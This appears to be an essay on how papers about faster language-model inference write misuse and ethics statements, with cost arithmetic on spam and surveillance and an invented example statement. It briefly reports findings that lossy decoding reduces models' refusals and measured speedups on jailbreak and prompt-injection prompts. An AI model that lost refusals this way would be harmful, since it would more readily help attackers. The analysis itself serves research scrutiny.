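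This creates some tension within the checklist. Authors have to state whether their research conforms to the code "in every respect", but a few lines later they read that they needn't mention deepfakes if their algorithm is generic. The code is probably meant to be read with common sense, because by the literal standard a faster graphics card would also facilitate fraud. An author can satisfy both passages with one sentence in the checklist, which NeurIPS accepts as a place to communicate consequences.

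ICML adapted its guidelines from this code but narrowed them. ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods. Risks from people applying general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways" may be outside the scope of the research, and authors need not cover them comprehensively. Criminals already use language models for fraud, so that risk is neither unforeseeable nor speculative, but an author could still rely on the exemption because the extra fraud caused by one particular speedup is speculative.

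ICML also allows the stock statement where the consequences are "well established" ones that come with progress in machine learning. This nearly reverses the 2018 proposal, in which Hecht and colleagues wanted authors to address a harm because it was widely known. At ICML, that can be a reason to say little about it. Under the two ICML provisions together, authors can leave out most of what they could write about misuse in a paper on a speedup, because the familiar risks count as well established and the rest as speculative. They still have to discuss a danger the method itself creates, such as when a lossy decoder makes a model refuse less often.

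ACL Rolling Review sets a lower threshold. It leaves out the deepfake examples and encourages researchers doing foundational work to discuss risks if they see "a path" to any application, without requiring the path to be direct. It suggests that they explain how they intend people to use the system and how to protect it against misuse. It also asks who might lose from the research and whether the work favours some languages over others. Researchers can measure this language gap for speculative decoding, which speeds up generation much less in languages such as Telugu than in English, and they can report it without having to predict misuse.

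## What authors of faster-inference papers write

Conference rules let researchers write a page about misuse or almost nothing, and people who work on faster inference have done both. Some say their method does no harm, and some attribute the harm to the model it speeds up. Others admit that making text cheaper to generate could also help spammers, and some of these suggest ways to prevent that.

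Most of the statements quoted here, from 2025 and 2026, come from searches for words such as "misuse" and "impact statement". Such searches miss papers that don't mention misuse, so the examples show what authors claim but not how often. Keyword counts would be unreliable too, because many authors leave the NeurIPS instructions in their checklists. *Think Before You Accept* (2025), a paper on speculative decoding, has the words "deepfakes" and "disinformation" in the instructions just below its answer on social effects, but the answer itself only refers readers to another section. Finding out how common each claim is would require reading a fixed set of papers, such as all those on speculative decoding at one conference.

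Papers on efficiency acknowledged the risk of misuse at least as early as 2023, when *QLoRA* said that people can abuse cheap fine-tuning. Finding out when such statements became common would require counting them for each year.

### Denied and inherited harm

*Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) contains the plainest denial of societal impact. The paper is about early exit, in which a model skips its remaining layers once its confidence in the next token is high enough. Its checklist says that the method is mostly about reducing risk and improving efficiency, and that "it does not add to any societal impact". "Risk" here probably means the risk of a wrong output, since the paper's subtitle mentions reliability. But the method saves its users electricity and money, which is a social effect. The denial makes sense only if it means the effect is too small or too general to be worth describing.

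Other papers acknowledge harm but attribute it to the underlying model. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026), which makes AI agents more efficient to run, identifies no direct harms beyond those of the base model, "which are inherited rather than introduced by our method". *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding* (2025) describes the harms as those of any generative language model: "disinformation, unsafe code generation, etc." *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) attributes misuse to "text generation broadly" and calls it "not qualitatively new at this scale".

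The claim that the risks are "not qualitatively new" is right about the kinds of harm, since people already use language models for disinformation. If a method is lossless, the claim is also right about each individual reply. But it leaves out how many replies people will generate, and that number could increase greatly without creating a new kind of harm.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the benefits that the same papers list. *Latent Action Reparameterization* includes "broader accessibility of agent systems" among its positive effects. This benefit must be new, since the method would otherwise add nothing to the base models. If lower computing requirements bring in new users, some of them may be criminals, and the method will have helped them gain access just as it helped the honest ones. Papers on agents should address this possibility even if such users would be few, because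 AISI found that agents complete more simulated intrusions when they can use more tokens.

"Inherited" has a weaker meaning in the diffusion paper, because a diffusion language model has no original model whose refusals it could keep. It inherits only the ways people might misuse it.

### Admissions of cheaper misuse

Draxler and colleagues write that faster inference could help people generate misinformation or automated spam "at higher volumes". The checklist in *LSVD* (2026), a paper on compressing models that process both images and text, says greater efficiency "may also make misuse easier" but names no particular misuse.

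*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) warns that better and cheaper generation could make it easier to produce "misleading, low-quality, or spam-like text at scale". The paper's own model is far from posing this risk. In one printed sample, generated without a prompt, NBC has contracts with major networks "like Fox and NBC". A spammer who can use a free chatbot has no reason to want such a model. The warning makes more sense as a prediction about later models of the same type, but it is unclear whether the authors meant those or their own.

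*SEED* (Lin, Pynadath and Zhang, 2026) gives the longest list of misuses: spam, phishing, disinformation, fake reviews, surveillance, impersonation and automated social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access). Its method is a form of speculative decoding in which a model's last few layers draft tokens and the whole model checks them. This speeds up writing text but not reading it, so it would help with some of these misuses much more than others.

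GPT-6 Astra's prices can illustrate the difference, though nobody has applied *SEED* to that model. Suppose someone uses it to write fake product reviews, each with a 50-token prompt and 200 tokens of output. Reading the prompt costs 0.05 cents and writing the review costs 1 cent. If writing became 2.7 times cheaper, the most that *SEED* could achieve, each review would cost 60% less. Now suppose a government uses the model to read private messages of 500 tokens each and write a five-token verdict on each. Reading a message costs 0.5 cents and writing the verdict costs 0.025 cents, so the same reduction in the cost of writing would save the government only 3%.

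Unusually for these statements, Lin and colleagues also suggest that later research test "whether acceleration changes the scale or detectability of potential misuse". Part of the answer follows from reasoning alone. A lossless speedup leaves the probability of every text unchanged, so it can't make an individual text harder to recognise as machine-written. It can change the number of texts, which is much harder to study.

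### Both claims in one statement

A lossless method can leave a model's risks unchanged and still make misuse cheaper, because the average harm from each request stays the same but the number of requests can grow.

*Where Draft Trees Lose Target Mass* (2026) says both that its method, TEV, "preserves the output distribution of the target model" and that greater efficiency "may also lower the cost of deploying language models at scale". It then concludes that people who use the method inherit the model's existing risks. That follows from the unchanged outputs, not from the lower cost. The lower cost implies that there could be more misuse, but the statement doesn't say so. It ends by making users responsible for evaluating the risks, which is sensible advice for a company that runs a chatbot, but scammers who use the method are unlikely to follow it.

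The ethics statement in *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* says more directly that the work adds no new capabilities but that more efficient inference could lower the cost of running existing models, "including for potentially harmful applications". It also warns that lossy methods may reduce quality by different amounts across tasks and languages, and recommends measuring quality as well as speed before deployment. None of the other statements discusses how a lossy method might affect the output.

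Even someone who followed this advice would miss the loss of refusals that Zhang and colleagues found a few months later, because a model can keep its ordinary quality while becoming less resistant to attacks.

### Similar wording

Many of the statements would still be true if they appeared in one of the other papers. Three of them describe the risks as inherited. For example, Lin and colleagues write that the risks are "not unique to SEED", and Chen and colleagues write in *LaCache* that they are "not specific to our method".

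The authors may have arrived at similar wording without copying from each other. Many of them answered the same checklist question, whose instructions give disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance as examples. AI tools may also make the wording more alike. *Where Draft Trees Lose Target Mass* discloses that its authors used such tools to polish the language, and Draxler and colleagues asked language models for feedback on their text. Neither disclosure mentions the ethics statement specifically.

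The strangest case is *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026), which aims to make reasoning models more efficient by shortening their reasoning. Its checklist answer to the question about positive and negative effects is "No", and the explanation reads as if an outsider were criticising the paper. According to the explanation, the missing discussion of dual use (use of the same technology for good or harm) is "a notable omission", and a more efficient reasoning model "could inadvertently lower the barrier to misuse". The explanation ends with "Authors are encouraged to add a Broader Impact section".

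The authors apparently pasted in feedback from a colleague or an AI tool, though it's unclear which, and forgot to act on it. The feedback explains how the method could help misusers more clearly than several statements that researchers wrote on purpose, since it mentions deceptive content "at lower cost". If a reviewer or a chatbot can write a sentence on misuse without knowing much about the method, such a sentence is weak evidence that the researchers considered the problem.

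### Benefits and safeguards

Chen and colleagues go further than most by weighing the benefits against the risks. They believe that the benefits of *LaCache*, such as lower costs and energy use, "outweigh the potential risks, provided that the technology is applied responsibly". This condition excludes most of the risk, because misuse is by definition not responsible.

Without the proviso, the claim depends on who the additional users are. Suppose a speedup leads to some extra use, of which a fraction m is harmful. Each harmless use is worth B to the user, and each harmful one costs its victims H. Then the benefits are greater if

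(1 − m) × B > m × H, or m < B/(B + H).

If a harmless reply is worth one cent and a harmful one does $10 of damage, the benefits exceed the harm only if fewer than about one extra reply in 1,000 is harmful. Savings on existing use would add to the benefits, so the threshold is somewhat higher. But *LaCache* contains no estimate of m, and its authors had no obvious way to get one.

The size of the speedup doesn't appear in the formula. A method that leads to only a little extra use brings less benefit as well as less harm. A small effect can therefore be a reason to write little, but it isn't evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks.

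*Bridging Draft Policy Misalignment* (2025) introduces GTO, a way to train better draft models for speculative decoding, and warns that faster generation could "increase the throughput of undesirable content". It recommends using GTO only with "content filters, rate limiting, audit logging, and red-teaming" (having testers attack the system to find weaknesses), and does not weigh the benefits.

Only rate limiting directly restricts the amount of text, and whether it works depends on what the provider limits. If an account is limited to 100 replies an hour, a faster model doesn't raise that number. If the account is limited to one request at a time, a model three times as fast gives it up to three times as many replies.

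The provider of a hosted model can apply all four safeguards. But the experiments in *Bridging Draft Policy Misalignment* used open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, and a spammer who runs one of these on their own computer has no reason to keep an audit log. Draxler and colleagues likewise call for monitoring and safeguards in a paper that links to its public code. Once code is public, its authors can recommend safeguards but can't enforce them. This isn't a reason to keep code secret, since publishing it lets other researchers check the results.

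### Missing facts

None of the passages quoted above gives the size of the speedup, although the papers measure it in detail. Marginal risk is usually best judged by the gain over the best earlier method, which an attacker could already use. This gain is often much smaller than the headline speedup.

| Method | Speed compared with ordinary generation | Gain over the best earlier method tested | Time in which falling prices would bring the same saving |
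|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel token prediction (Draxler and colleagues) | 2.4 times | 2.6% | 4 to 6 days |
| GTO (*Bridging Draft Policy Misalignment*) | 2.7 to 5.6 times, depending on the model | 7.7% on average | About 2 weeks |
| *SEED* (Lin and colleagues) | Up to 2.7 times | 28% | 6 to 8 weeks |

The last column assumes that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's rough estimate, and that the buyer gets the whole gain. Both assumptions favor the idea that a single paper matters.

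The GTO figures also come from tests with one request at a time, so they show that a single user waits less, whereas the ethics statement is about throughput. Speculative decoding usually helps less on a busy machine, so a spammer who keeps a chip fully occupied may gain less than 7.7%. Someone also has to train the draft model first. *Bridging Draft Policy Misalignment* gave a competing draft model 200 extra hours of training on a data-centre chip to make the comparison fair, which suggests that GTO needs about as much. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs $400. A 7.7% gain in speed cuts the cost of generation by about 7%, so an attacker who trained the model alone would have to spend about $5,600 on generation to recover the training cost. An attacker can avoid this expense if somebody publishes the trained draft model.

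A statement could also explain who benefits from the speedup. *HCInfer* (2026) keeps a rounded, or quantised, copy of a model on a consumer graphics card and uses the computer's main processor to correct the rounding errors. Its peak speed is 10.4 times that of the full-precision model. The speedup goes directly to people who run models on their own computers, where no provider sets a price or watches for fraud. But many of them would otherwise have used an ordinary quantised copy, so their actual speedup is probably smaller.

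A method can be lossless at one setting and lossy at another. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a setting that controls how strictly the software checks drafted tokens. At 1, the software keeps a drafted token only if it ranks first in the main model's probabilities, so the text is exactly what that model would produce by always choosing its most probable token. At higher settings, the software also accepts tokens ranked second, third and so on, so the text can differ.

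*SEED* checks every drafted token against the full model, but Lin and colleagues first give that model additional training, so the check uses a slightly different model from the original. In one test, they started with a model already trained on school mathematics. The additional training raised its speed from 37.9 to 90.6 tokens a second and barely changed its accuracy, from 56.3% to 56.5%. They used base models, which haven't had the later training that teaches chatbots to refuse requests. The results therefore can't show whether a chatbot would still refuse those requests, and anyone who applies the method to one should test that.

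Some methods that speed up inference also improve the output. In *Attention-Based Sampler for Diffusion Language Models*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) change the order in which a diffusion model fills in blanks, and report better accuracy as well as more speed. The claim that such a method adds "no new capabilities" would need an argument. NeurIPS explicitly allows authors to mention misuse when they improve the quality of a generative model.

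Speedups measured on ordinary tasks can also overstate what attackers gain. In tests of lossy decoding by Zhang and colleagues, a pair of Qwen3 models ran 1.79 times as fast as normal on ordinary tasks but only 1.49 times as fast on jailbreaks and prompt injections.

The statements could also better identify the misuse that depends on cost. They mostly mention spam and disinformation, two of the usual examples, but cheaper text makes little difference to an influence operation with paid staff. None mentions computer intrusion by agents or theft from smart contracts, where generation can be nearly the whole cost.

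### The case for brevity

There are good reasons to write only a sentence or two about misuse. Most methods improve only slightly on earlier ones, and falling prices would soon have produced the same saving. A paragraph about fraud in a paper that makes generation 3% faster could mislead readers about the paper's importance. It would also leave less space to describe the method or less time to test it.

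Researchers don't know how much of the saving from faster inference a provider will pass on, or how many criminals would respond to a lower price. If 50 teams each wrote a page of guesses, readers would learn little. A conference could commission one careful study of misuse for everyone to cite.

For a truly lossless method, a short statement can be complete. "The outputs are unchanged, but people can produce more of them for the same money" covers both factors in the expected harm. The statement in *Where Draft Trees Lose Target Mass* comes close to this, and a longer list of possible crimes would not make it more accurate.

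But these reasons don't justify leaving out what the researchers already know. Draxler and colleagues print a table that compares their method with nine others, and *Bridging Draft Policy Misalignment* gives the batch size of its tests. Researchers can copy such facts into the ethics statement in a few minutes and leave predictions about crime to others. Testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests takes longer, but a few hundred prompts are enough to reveal a large drop in refusals, and researchers who have just run several benchmarks already have the equipment.

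### A worked example

A more informative statement can still be short. Suppose a team has invented a lossless decoding method with a threefold speedup, compared it with earlier methods, measured it on a busy server and tested its refusals. The following statement is an illustration, and all its figures are invented:

> Our method generates text three times as fast as ordinary decoding when a graphics card serves one user, and 10% faster than the best earlier method. At 64 simultaneous requests, it is 1.2 times as fast as ordinary decoding. It leaves output probabilities unchanged except for rounding. The original model refused 461 of 500 harmful requests, and the faster version refused 463. Our code is public, so anyone who runs an open-weight model gets the full gain. Providers of hosted models can limit its use. The method could increase misuse that relies on many automated attempts, most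 of which fail, such as searching for software flaws to exploit. We expect little effect on scams that depend on paid staff. We have no data on how criminals would respond.
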